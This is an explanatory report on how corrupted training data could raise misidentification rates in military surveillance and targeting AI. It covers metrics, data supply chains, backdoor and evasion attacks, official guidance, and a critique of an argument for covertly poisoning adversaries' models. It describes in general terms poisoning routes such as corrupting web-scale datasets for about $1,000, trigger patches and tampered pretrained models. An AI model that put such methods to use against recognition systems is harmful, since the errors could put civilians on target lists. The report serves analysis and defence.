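# Corrupted Training Data and Misidentification in Military Surveillance and Targeting AI: The Risk and How It Is Assessed

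## What do military recognition models do, and what counts as a misidentification?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and names their type, such as tank, truck, destroyer or hangar. It is part of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and interpretation of information about an opponent or an area. Armed forces want ATR because their sensors record far more than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a company that operates imaging satellites, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites the estimate.

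Current ATR relies largely on machine learning, in which a model learns from examples instead of written descriptions of each target. To train a model to recognize tanks, developers collect images in which people have marked the tanks, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the marks. If some of those examples are wrong, because an annotator made a mistake or an opponent tampered with them, the model may misidentify objects in the field. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, warn that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. The size of the effect, and how it could be detected, depend first on what counts as an error.

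### From image to target list

Suppose a drone records an image of a road with an ordinary camera, an infrared camera or synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works day or night and through cloud. A model searches the image for the kinds of object it was trained to recognize, and returns a box, a name and a score for each one it finds. The US military's Maven Smart System shows the box in yellow on the user's screen, according to CSIS, and an analyst then reviews the label.

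A confirmed detection goes through several more steps before a unit fires on the target. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. Soldiers practised finding potential targets, identifying and locating them, filtering them down to the lawful and valid ones, ranking those, assigning them to firing units, and firing. The software passes each target's file from analyst to decision-maker to firing unit, then back to analysts who examine the damage.

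The recognition model comes first in that chain. It labels an object, such as a truck, by what it looks like. Whether the truck is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what, which the model's classes don't cover. The label still affects which objects receive further attention. A civilian car labeled as a tank enters the queue as a candidate target, and the model can also cause a real tank to be overlooked by labeling it as a car.

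The analyst's review is the obvious safeguard against the first of these mistakes. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) writes that when a classifier reports a tank, a person can check the sensor data, which he calls simple in concept but difficult in practice. One difficulty is speed. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) reviews Katrina Manson's book on Maven, in which an officer recalls agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

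### What is public about Maven

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to apply AI to drone video, includes the models that recognise objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by Palantir, displays those models' detections alongside many other feeds. According to CSIS, it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the number of users had doubled since January, and that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) described the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of that war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote in March that humans would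 always make the final decision on what to shoot, a statement that opens *Beyond Targeting* (CSET, 2026), a study from a Georgetown University research centre.

Maven's image recognition and the language models that Palantir has added to the platform are separate components, though press coverage often conflates them. Computer-vision models, trained or tuned for the task, find and label objects in satellite and drone imagery. The language models are in another layer, where users ask questions about documents and about patterns across thousands of detections, and receive suggested courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was long the language model used there, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was about to replace it in classified work. Changing the language model does not affect the vision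 models, but a language model that summarises a week of detections repeats any wrong labels among them. Pfaff notes that the language model's conclusions are harder to check, since there is often no sensor record to compare them with.

According to Bresnick and Probasco, Russia, China and Israel are also adopting decision-support systems, but not all such systems recognise objects in images. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) criticises two Israeli examples, Gospel and Lavender, for their fallible use of personal information, which is prone to different errors than images are.

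Public figures on Maven's accuracy are few and old. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in its early deployments. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from 2024, put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent and human analysts' at 84 percent. CSIS says performance has improved dramatically since then but gives no rate. Even the 2024 comparison doesn't show what the wrong answers were, which is the most useful thing to know, because mistaking a tank for a truck lowers the percentage as much as mistaking a family car for a tank.

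### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier takes one image, usually a crop centred on a single object, and assigns it one class from a fixed list. A basic classifier always assigns a class, so if the list consists of tank, military truck and civilian car, it will label a photograph of a haystack as one of the three. Much of the research on radar target recognition tests models of this type, including most work with MSTAR, a public US set of radar images of military vehicles.

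An object detector places a box around every object it finds in a whole scene and assigns each box a class. Maven's models do this on drone video. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists ways a detector can fail: a wrong class, a box in the wrong place, too many detections or no detection.

To score a detector, the tester first pairs the model's boxes with the true ones. Two boxes commonly count as a pair if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. A misidentification is a paired box that gives the object the wrong class. If a true object has no matching box, the detector missed it. A box that matches no true object is a false detection. The denominator of the misidentification rate should include missed objects. If a detector misses 40 of 100 cars and labels 6 of the other 60 as tanks, its rate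 of misidentifying cars as tanks is 6 percent. Leaving out the missed cars would raise the reported rate to 10 percent.

### Training and testing

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides the life of such a model into a training stage and a deployment stage. During training, an algorithm receives labelled images. Each label gives the class recorded as correct and, for a detector, the box around the object. The model produces an answer for an image, a formula called the loss function turns the gap between answer and label into a number, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make that number smaller. It repeats this over the whole collection, often dozens of times. The algorithm can't check a label against the real vehicle, so it trains the model to reproduce wrong labels in the same way as correct ones.

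A model can also memorise its examples, so developers set aside some labelled images before training and use them only to measure performance. A good result on this held-out test set suggests that the model will perform well on new images, as long as they resemble the test images. Probasco recounts how soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps saw an algorithm's performance deteriorate as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. A less obvious condition is that the test labels must be correct. Testers often split one collection into training and test sets, so both contain the same faults. If a model learns a systematic labelling error, it will repeat the error on the test images and be marked correct, because the test labels are wrong in the same way.

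A classifier typically gives each class a confidence score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. A car with a loaded roof rack, photographed from above, might get 0.55 for tank, 0.30 for military truck and 0.15 for civilian car. Under the simplest rule, the system chooses the class with the highest score, so it would label this car a tank. Operators can add a decision threshold, so that the screen shows "tank" only when the score reaches, say, 0.8. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of being right only if someone has compared the model's scores with actual outcomes and found that they match.

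### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix shows test results with the true classes in rows and the model's answers in columns. The TNO team built a small collection of public images with three classes, civilian car, military truck and military tank. The example here uses those classes with invented counts. In it, a classifier has labeled 1,000 test objects, giving each the class with the highest score.

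| True class | Named tank | Named military truck | Named civilian car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 485 | 12 | 3 | 500 |
| Military truck | 10 | 386 | 4 | 400 |
| Civilian car | 12 | 8 | 80 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these nine counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy: share of all objects named correctly | (485 + 386 + 80) / 1,000 | 95.1% |
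| Misidentification rate, civilian car as tank | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| False alarm rate for tank: share of non-tanks named tank | (10 + 12) / 500 | 4.4% |
| Miss rate for tank: share of tanks named something else | (12 + 3) / 500 | 3% |
| Precision for tank: share of "tank" answers that are tanks | 485 / (485 + 10 + 12) | 95.7% |
| F1 for tank | see below | 96.3% |

F1 combines precision and recall. Recall is the share of actual tanks that the model labels as tanks, here 97 percent (100 percent minus the miss rate). F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either precision or recall is low.

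A developer could truthfully describe this model as 95 percent accurate, with precision and recall for tanks also above 95 percent, even though it labels roughly one civilian car in eight as a tank. Cars make up only a tenth of the test set, so even a severe fault in classifying them barely lowers overall accuracy. The false alarm rate also obscures the problem because it pools the cars with 400 trucks that the model rarely mistakes for tanks.

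A second hypothetical model is better on tanks and worse on cars. It classifies 497 of the 500 tanks correctly, 2 as trucks and 1 as a car. Its truck row is unchanged. Of the 100 cars, it classifies 68 correctly, 24 as tanks and 8 as trucks. Overall accuracy is still 95.1 percent and F1 for tank rises slightly, to 96.4 percent, but the model misidentifies civilian cars as tanks twice as often as the first. The average F1 over all three classes falls from 92.6 to 90.7 percent, but a two-point drop could have many causes, and the average doesn't show that the problem is with cars.

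Published results often include only figures of this kind. Liezenga and colleagues report a mean F1 of 94.2 and 94.9 percent for their two detectors trained on clean data. They chose F1 over mean average precision, the more common score for detectors, because the attack they studied targeted only the class, and mean average precision also rewards finding the objects and placing the boxes well. That choice was sensible for their purpose, but mean F1 does not show how often a detector mistakes one particular class for another.

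Precision changes with the mix of objects even when the model stays the same. If the first table had 1,000 cars instead of 100 and the model still misidentified 12 percent of them as tanks, 120 cars would be labeled "tank", and precision for tanks would drop from 95.7 to 78.9 percent. Adding more cars of the same kind does not change the misidentification rate, because that rate is calculated within the row for cars.

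Changing the threshold changes all of these numbers. Suppose the first model's screen shows "tank" only at scores of 0.8 or higher, and that 440 of the 485 correctly named tanks reach that score, along with 3 of the 10 trucks and 4 of the 12 cars mistaken for tanks. The rate for cars shown as tanks falls from 12 to 4 percent, but the miss rate for tanks rises from 3 to 12 percent. A unit that fears overlooking armour will want the lower threshold, and a unit operating in a town will want the higher one, even if both use the same model. A comparison between a model trained on suspect data and one trained on clean data has to use the same threshold for both, because a stricter setting may hide the damage.

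### Corrupted training data and deceptive inputs

An opponent can attack a recognition model at either of NIST's two stages, training or deployment. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the resulting model is faulty. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a finished model, which may be sound, for instance by putting a pattern on a vehicle that causes the model to assign it the wrong class. Camouflage and decoys are older methods related to evasion.

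Evasion changes the model's output only for the altered object, so a test on ordinary images will show no change. Poisoning can change the output for unaltered objects, including civilians' cars, and every copy of the model has the same fault. A backdoor combines features of both: corrupted training examples teach the model to err when a particular pattern is present, and the pattern must appear again when the model is used. Liezenga and colleagues consider the case of a patch fixed to a tank or a building. A backdoor counts as poisoning because the error depends on what the model learned from the corrupted examples.

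Accidental labeling errors involve no attacker, and NIST leaves them out of its taxonomy. In a confusion matrix, they can look the same as sabotage. If a model classifies 24 of 100 cars as tanks, that count doesn't show whether careless annotators or an opponent supplied the bad labels, and finding out requires examining the training data.

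## Where do their training data come from, and how could they be corrupted?

The examples that train a military recognition model usually come from several organisations. The developer of a military truck detector, for example, might start with a model that a technology company has trained on millions of everyday photographs. The developer then trains it further on drone video from the armed forces, commercial satellite images, a public dataset of vehicles seen from above, and computer-generated pictures of trucks for which there are too few real photographs. A contractor's staff draw boxes around the vehicles and enter their class names. If allied forces want a common model but won't hand over their images, each can train a copy on its own premises and share only the resulting changes to the weights, a method called federated learning.

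### Why military data are scarce

Armed forces have plenty of images but too few labelled images of the right objects. An opponent's newest missile launcher may appear in only a few dozen frames, few people can identify it with confidence, and secrecy rules limit who may see the frames. A force that wants 50 examples of each of 20 vehicle types for every combination of eight directions, four seasons and two kinds of sensor has to label 64,000 objects, and it needs more whenever a new vehicle or camera appears.

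Liezenga and colleagues had to build their own collection because of this scarcity. They say that developing military vision systems without public datasets or pretrained models is extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible.

Much of what a model learns in pretraining carries over to military images. It learns to pick out edges, textures and common shapes such as wheels, which trucks in a war zone share with trucks on a motorway. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller military collection. Khlaaf and colleagues report that commercial laboratories are working with armed forces to fine-tune foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on broad data. They also cite a proposal to use pictures from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to help Pentagon computers "see" conditions on the battlefield.

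### What could go wrong at each source

Missing labels, unlike wrong ones, mainly cause a model to miss objects. If an annotator boxes four trucks in a scene and overlooks a fifth, the training procedure treats the fifth as background and penalises the model for detecting it. Someone can also alter the images themselves, so that the model learns to associate the alteration with a class. The labels may still be correct, in which case checking them alone would not reveal the problem. Developers can also receive a pretrained model that is already faulty, without the images that caused the fault.

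The table shows where each fault could enter. Several of the controls come from two official guidance documents. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* (2025) with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. Its intended readers include defence suppliers. In March 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which covers supply chain risks.

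| Source | Corruption that could enter | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Military's own imagery | Wrong or missing labels; images altered in storage | Restricted access; signed record of every change |
| Commercial satellite images | Altered images; wrong date, place or sensor details | Supplier's digital signature; comparison with a second supplier |
| Public datasets | Wrong or missing labels; images altered before or after publication | Hashes; isolation and inspection before use |
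| Contracted labelling | Wrong or missing labels, scattered or consistent | Several annotators per image; expert spot checks |
| Synthetic images | Unrealistic detail; one labelling error repeated throughout | Tests on real images |
| Pretrained models | A model that is already corrupted | List of training sources; signature; the buyer's own tests |
| Jointly trained models | One party's bad data or altered weight changes | Comparison between parties; tests on trusted images |

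Some of the largest public image datasets are lists of web addresses, so the picture at an address can change after the curator has approved it. NSA estimates that an attacker could in many instances gain enough control of such a dataset to poison it for roughly $1,000. Developers can detect altered images using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so a developer who recomputes it after downloading an image can tell whether the file still matches the one the publisher listed. NSA recommends discarding every file that fails this check and recording any later changes, even routine ones such as cropping, as new entries.

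NCSC-NZ points out that a hash check only compares a file with its source, so it can't detect anything that happened before publication. Certificates have a similar weakness. NSA suggests that buyers require suppliers of datasets and models to attest that their products are free of known compromised data, but a supplier that hasn't noticed the corruption can honestly sign such a statement.

When labelling is contracted out, the labels can be wrong even if every file is authentic. Comparing several people's labels for the same image can catch careless slips, but not a mistake they all share. If the written instructions lead every annotator to call a civilian flatbed a military truck, their labels will agree, and correcting them will require someone who knows the vehicle or a record of what was at the site. Decoys cause the same problem in the military's own imagery when annotators mistake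 them for real vehicles.

The software that generates synthetic images also labels them, which prevents manual labeling mistakes but repeats any programming error across the whole dataset. NCSC-NZ advises developers to prefer real data or give it more weight, because the process of generating synthetic data can introduce bias.

Some faults in a pretrained model are more likely than others to survive fine-tuning. Developers normally replace the part of the network that assigns the original classes, so there is no obvious way for images of two dog breeds mislabeled in a public dataset to make the fine-tuned model confuse cars with tanks. A backdoor, or a distortion in the features that the model reuses, is more likely to survive.

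Federated learning keeps each partner's images secret, so the coordinator cannot check them for wrong labels. Comparing the partners' model updates may reveal an unusual one. But updates trained on correct labels also differ, for instance when one partner's images show vehicles in desert and another's show them in forest.

Both sets of guidance also recommend ensembles, in which developers train several models on different data and compare their answers. If one dataset is faulty, the model trained on it should give different answers from the rest. This method is less useful when data are scarce. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the RAND researchers Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues considered dividing a training set among several models so that a force could replace one whose details an opponent had stolen. They concluded that this would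 generally do more harm than good unless data were unlimited, because a model trained on only part of the data is weaker and easier to deceive.

### Who has warned of the threat

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues mainly that many organisations are vulnerable because they build on the same public datasets, pretrained models and software tools. Hershkovitz writes that defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public foundation models, so an opponent could influence a classified model without breaching a classified network. Ordinary evaluation might not reveal the damage, because a well-designed attack leaves performance on clean test data intact. Cleaning data before training can also hide tampering if it removes the superficial irregularities that would have revealed it.

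For surveillance and targeting, Hershkovitz describes missed enemy forces, false identifications that lead to attacks on friendly troops, and systematic misclassification of military equipment. The memorandum gives no error rates for these scenarios, and its citations support them less well than their number suggests. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, by Conti, proposes covertly poisoning adversaries' AI and expects similar attempts against US systems. The RAND study examined altered inputs to finished models and rated the risk lower than academic research implies. To illustrate how a small pattern can activate latent poisoning, the memorandum also cites a 2018 experiment in which a sticker made models read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Those models were trained on uncorrupted data, so the experiment demonstrated evasion rather than poisoning.

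Bresnick and Probasco warn about data corruption because so many armed forces now rely on AI analysis, and they add that corruption could also have profound effects on civilian uses of data. They note that even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. Such reliance gives an opponent a motive to corrupt data, but it doesn't show that an attempt would succeed.

In its guidance, the NSA reasons that a model learns its decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. Errors in a third party's dataset can affect the models trained on it and any models built from them. The NSA calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets a viable threat because it requires little money and no particularly sophisticated method. This threat applies to a military recognition model to the extent that its developer uses such data, directly or through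 a pretrained model.

The warnings differ on what an attack would look like in operation. NSA considers a gradual decline in performance more likely to be drift, which occurs as conditions move away from those in the training data, and an abrupt change more likely to be an attack. Hershkovitz expects poisoned logistics and maintenance models to fail in ways that look like drift. A recognition model trained on corrupted data may show neither a gradual decline nor an abrupt change, because the fault is present from its first day of use.

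Khlaaf and colleagues go furthest, concluding that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models altogether. That would close one route for corruption, but it would also remove one of the main remedies for scarce data, one that Liezenga and colleagues consider sometimes indispensable.

### Why many published attacks may not work

Liezenga and colleagues set aside a large part of the research literature as unrealistic for military use. Many published attacks assume that the attacker can add invisible changes to images, which the Dutch team considers improbable because armed forces strictly protect their data and imaging equipment. The team also expects testers to notice a model that fails completely on one class without any trigger. It therefore concentrated on visible patches, but its own experiment raised doubts about how practical that attack is, too.

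The argument that tight control prevents corruption is strong for data that never leave military hands. Tight control also defeats some attacks that begin elsewhere. For example, if an opponent corrupts a public dataset to plant a backdoor that responds only to an invisible pattern, they would still have to add that pattern to the drone's live image inside a protected system.

It is weaker against corrupted public data that cause errors on ordinary images, because the opponent then needs no access to the drone. Liezenga and colleagues themselves assume that developers won't inspect large public datasets in full, because this is infeasible in most cases. A fault also doesn't have to disable a whole class. As the earlier confusion-matrix example showed, a model can mistake twice as many cars for tanks with no change in overall accuracy.

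Zhang and colleagues reach a similar position through different reasoning. They imagine a US force looking for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. An opponent who could change the images inside US networks could also launch more destructive attacks there, so they assume the opponent must change the physical object instead. These physical attacks require extensive knowledge of the model, and ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective.

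They found the models easy to fool, and their reassurance comes from the difficulty of carrying out an attack. In a test on a small public image collection, the team altered the images without knowing the target model's design or having its training data, and accuracy still fell from 73 to 18 percent. The study covers only attempts to hide objects and leaves decoys, and the false detections they cause, for future work. It therefore doesn't address the error that would put a civilian car in the queue of candidate targets.

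One of its proposed safeguards could also help against corrupted training data. If a camera model classifies an object as a tank and a radar model trained on separate data doesn't, an analyst has reason to look again. The benefit is smaller if the labels for both models came from the same faulty list of vehicles. Hershkovitz is more pessimistic about satellites, arguing that neither human observers nor redundant sensors can check misclassified objects, so a poisoned satellite classifier might go undetected for months. That may be true of objects in orbit, but it is too broad a claim for vehicles on the ground, which drones and other satellites can often observe too.

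### The record of real cases

Neither Hershkovitz nor the two sets of official guidance name a fielded military recognition model that an opponent has poisoned. NCSC-NZ and its partners do state that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data", citing joint reporting on AI data security. This is apparently the 2025 NSA guidance, which describes methods and research demonstrations but identifies no incident. NCSC-NZ and its partners add that 2025 research found that several organisations had been victims, but they do not name the organisations or the systems involved.

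Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases as real-world poisoning, but two are research demonstrations and none involves military imagery. In one of the two real events, users of Microsoft's deployed chatbot Tay quickly changed its behaviour through their messages in 2016. In the other, the Russian-linked Pravda network has placed manipulated material in open sources, including Wikipedia, and the danger Hershkovitz describes is that language models may later absorb it. The first demonstration, from 2023, concerned Wikipedia and LAION, a large public collection of web images, and NSA describes it as an investigation of possible methods. The second, from 2018, showed that small changes to medical data could mislead a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

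The evidence of tampering with shared models is firmer, though the tampering has a different purpose. NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research which found that people continue to upload model files containing malicious content to popular sharing platforms, and that security checks fail to flag them. These files can run harmful software on the computer that opens them, but they are not known cases of models trained to misidentify vehicles.

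The lack of a public case of a poisoned targeting model is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because an armed force might not detect the poisoning and would have good reason to keep it secret if it did. The lack of cases also gives no basis for estimating how often attacks might happen. Accidental errors are easier to document because researchers can inspect public datasets and count the wrong labels.

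## How should a claim about raised misidentification be stated?

In June 2025 Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argued in an article for West Point's Lieber Institute that the United States should covertly poison the training data of its adversaries' military AI. In the same article he objected to the claim that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification" and proposed more careful wording.

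He argues for poisoning mainly because he thinks it takes few resources to carry out and many to detect and repair. Even if the adversary keeps using the damaged system, he expects its forces to trust the system less, hesitate, and fall back on slower human decisions. He thinks the United States is itself particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

Conti places such operations under Title 50 of the US Code, where covert action requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. He doesn't think the law of armed conflict binds them in peacetime, but he uses its principles as a guide. One is military necessity, which he takes to mean that an action must offer a concrete military advantage. He examines the technical claim under this principle, writing that targeted corruption of the data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification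 by adversary models", which would erode the adversary's advantage in decision-making.

### What the new wording leaves open

Conti is right to drop "ensure", because a model trained on some wrong labels can still identify most objects correctly, and nobody can guarantee how it will label a particular vehicle. But his replacement is compatible with almost any result. If a model trained on clean data labels 2 percent of civilian cars as tanks, a corrupted model that did so for 2.1 percent would confirm the claim, and so would one that did so for 60 percent. Even an unchanged rate wouldn't contradict it, because "may" allows for no increase.

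The word "misidentification" is also too broad. In Conti's example, an enemy drone fails to recognise US equipment, an error that would protect American vehicles. The word also covers a drone mistaking a school bus for an armoured vehicle. The claim about decision-making needs separate evidence, since analysts may catch the extra errors.

Conti was correcting an overstatement for an audience of lawyers, but the missing numbers still matter because his argument depends on them. He writes that poisoning satisfies the requirement of necessity, and that the goal is "controlled degradation" of the adversary's decisions. An effect that may be zero doesn't establish a concrete advantage, and planners can't call a degradation controlled unless they know roughly how large it is and which objects it affects.

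### Defining the effect

A testable claim compares two probabilities:

Effect = P(named b | truly a, corrupted training) − P(named b | truly a, clean training)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that". If a is a civilian car and b is a tank, the effect is the chance that a model trained on corrupted data labels a car as a tank, minus that chance for a model trained on clean data. Testers estimate each probability with a misidentification rate. The result applies to a stated corruption share, training procedure and test population.

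A claim about raised misidentification should give the number of corrupted training examples as well as the corruption share, which is the fraction of training examples that are corrupted. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of published attacks on image classifiers, held the share at 1 percent while varying the size of the training set, and the attacks' performance changed with no consistent trend. The benchmark also found that success depended heavily on the pair of classes involved. Earlier papers had often tested only particular pairs, and the success rates changed greatly when the pairs were random. A result for cars misidentified as tanks is therefore weak evidence about ambulances misidentified as armoured carriers.

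Both groups of models need the same training procedure, including the model's design, any pretrained model it starts from, and how long training lasts. Otherwise, the difference between the groups will include the effect of whatever else changed. If 800 images of cars have the wrong label, the clean dataset should contain the same 800 images with the right one, because deleting them would also make the dataset smaller. If an opponent added images, the natural comparison is the dataset without them.

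The test population is the set of objects the claim covers, such as civilian cars in daylight drone images of one region. The test uses a sample of these objects with verified labels and applies the same decision threshold to every model.

The denominator of the percentage also matters. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, defines the rate of false positives as the rate at which a system classifies non-targets as targets. His worked examples instead use the share of proposed targets that are false (100 percent minus precision), which depends on the mix of targets and non-targets. If a model correctly identifies 95 of 100 tanks but labels 2 percent of 10,000 civilian cars as tanks, 200 of the 295 objects it labels as tanks are cars. Its false positive rate is 2 percent by Wolf's definition but 68 percent as calculated in his examples.

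### Percentage points and factors

Suppose corruption raises the share of cars misidentified as tanks from 2 to 5 percent. The absolute change is 3 percentage points, and the relative change is a factor of 2.5. Stating that errors rose "by 3 percent" is ambiguous, because it could also mean a rise from 2 to 2.06 percent.

Readers need both the absolute change and the factor because either can mislead on its own. A rise from 0.02 to 0.05 percent is also a factor of 2.5, but among 10,000 cars it means only 3 more named as tanks, compared with 300 more in the original example. A rise from 40 to 43 percent also adds 300 errors, but the model was already useless for telling cars from tanks. The absolute change gives the number of additional errors to expect, and the factor shows how far a unit would underestimate errors if it relied on its past experience with a clean model.

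Wolf gives an example in which a precaution halves the false positives. For every 1,000 proposed targets, it would remove 100 false ones if 2 in 10 are false, but only 5 if 1 in 100 are. The delay and the amount of computing might be the same in both cases.

The factor is undefined when the baseline is zero. If clean models misidentified none of 500 cars as tanks and corrupted models misidentified 4, the report should give those counts instead.

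### What to compare an attack success rate with

Studies of backdoors usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), which tests a defence against poisoning, counts an image with the trigger patch as a success only if the model assigns it to that class, and does not count errors into any other wrong class. The count can include images that the model would have assigned to the attacker's class without the patch, or that a model trained on clean data would also have assigned to it.

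In an invented example, an attacker wants the model to label tanks as civilian cars when they carry a patch. The tester shows the same tanks, with and without the patch, to both kinds of model.

| Training data | Tanks named as cars, no patch | Tanks named as cars, with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 12% |
| Corrupted | 5% | 30% |

The backdoor caused only part of the 30 percent attack success rate. In the clean model, the patch raises the rate by 8 points, perhaps because it hides part of the tank. In the corrupted model, it raises the rate by 25 points. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of what the backdoor added. Applying the definition of the effect directly to the patched tanks gives 30 − 12 = 18 points, which includes one point of general damage that also appears without the patch.

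### One trained model is one observation

Training the same design twice on the same images usually produces two different models, because training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Comparing one corrupted model with one clean model therefore cannot separate the effect of corruption from chance differences between seeds.

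Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one model design with 500 random seeds on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracies around 90.5 percent were as common as those around 91 percent, so a half-point difference could come from the seed alone. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, found pairs of seeds whose accuracies differed by more than a point on the same images. The average accuracy was 94.42 percent, but some seeds exceeded 95 percent, making over a tenth fewer errors than the average.

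Jordan also found that runs that did well on one part of the test images did no better than average on another. Much of the apparent difference behind these gaps was therefore luck with particular test images, and a larger test would shrink it. However, *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) notes that models with nearly the same accuracy may still differ significantly in the functions they have learned.

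Other properties can vary far more than accuracy from seed to seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a model's answer is mathematically guaranteed to stay the same when an image changes slightly. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, was 28.8 percent across ten seeds, compared with the 0.1 percent Picard found for accuracy on a large photograph collection. Neither figure shows how much the rate of cars misidentified as tanks varies, so testers have to measure that separately.

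Suppose researchers train five models on clean data and five on corrupted data, then test each on the same 2,000 civilian cars. These invented results give the percentage of cars that each model labels as tanks.

| Training data | Five runs, lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Corrupted | 2.6, 4.1, 4.9, 5.8, 7.6 | 5.0 |

A tester who had trained only one model of each kind might have got 2.9 for the clean model and 2.6 for the corrupted one, and concluded that corruption slightly helps. Another might have got 1.2 and 7.6, and reported a sixfold increase. Testing those two models on another 50,000 cars would measure each more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the next training run would turn out.

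The runs should also corrupt different examples if the claim is about that kind of corruption in general, because otherwise all five results depend on one selection of images. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* draws a new target, attacker's class, set of corrupted images and initial weights for each trial. Such trials take a lot of computation, and according to the 2020 benchmark, poisoning papers often run very few.

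### The average model and the deployed one

The 5 percent average is the misidentification rate to expect from a model before it is trained on this kind of corrupted data. An armed force that already has a model wants that model's own rate, which it can measure directly on suitable test images. The average is a poor substitute because the rates of the five corrupted models range from 2.6 to 7.6 percent.

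The deployed model's misidentification rate doesn't show whether corruption caused its errors. A model that mislabels 2.6 percent of cars as tanks could belong to either group in the table. A rate of 7.6 percent would be well outside the clean range and would justify an investigation, but images from an unfamiliar region could produce the same rate. To attribute errors to corruption, investigators need evidence about the training data or a comparison with clean models on the same test.

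### Measured rates and words such as "likely"

Intelligence analysts often have to judge someone else's model without being able to test it. They might write that an opponent's model is "likely" to have learned from a corrupted dataset. That is a judgement about one event based on incomplete evidence, whereas the 5 percent is a counted frequency. A report should distinguish the two and give the range that "likely" stands for, such as 60 to 80 percent, because readers will otherwise supply their own.

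Conti's phrase "increase the likelihood" makes it easy to confuse a rise in likelihood with a high likelihood. After a rise from 2 to 5 percent, a model is more likely than before to misidentify a car as a tank, but it is still unlikely to, since it won't make this error for 95 cars in 100.

Readers can do more with separate figures for the likelihood of corruption and the size of its effect, because multiplying them together can hide the distinction. If an analyst sees a 70 percent chance that the opponent used the corrupted data, and such data raise the misidentification rate by 3 percentage points on average, the expected rise is 2.1 points. That figure may help someone planning for many such models, but it doesn't describe a single model well, since the average rise is 3 points if the opponent used the data and zero if it didn't.

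### Why the law depends on expected effects

The law of armed conflict judges many decisions by what the people making them could expect. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the International Committee of the Red Cross prints in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Applying this rule requires a forecast of both the harm and the advantage, whereas Conti's "may" expresses only a possibility.

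The treaty also requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and attack planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States isn't a party to the treaty, as Bobenrieth notes in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). But Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably also customary law, which generally binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

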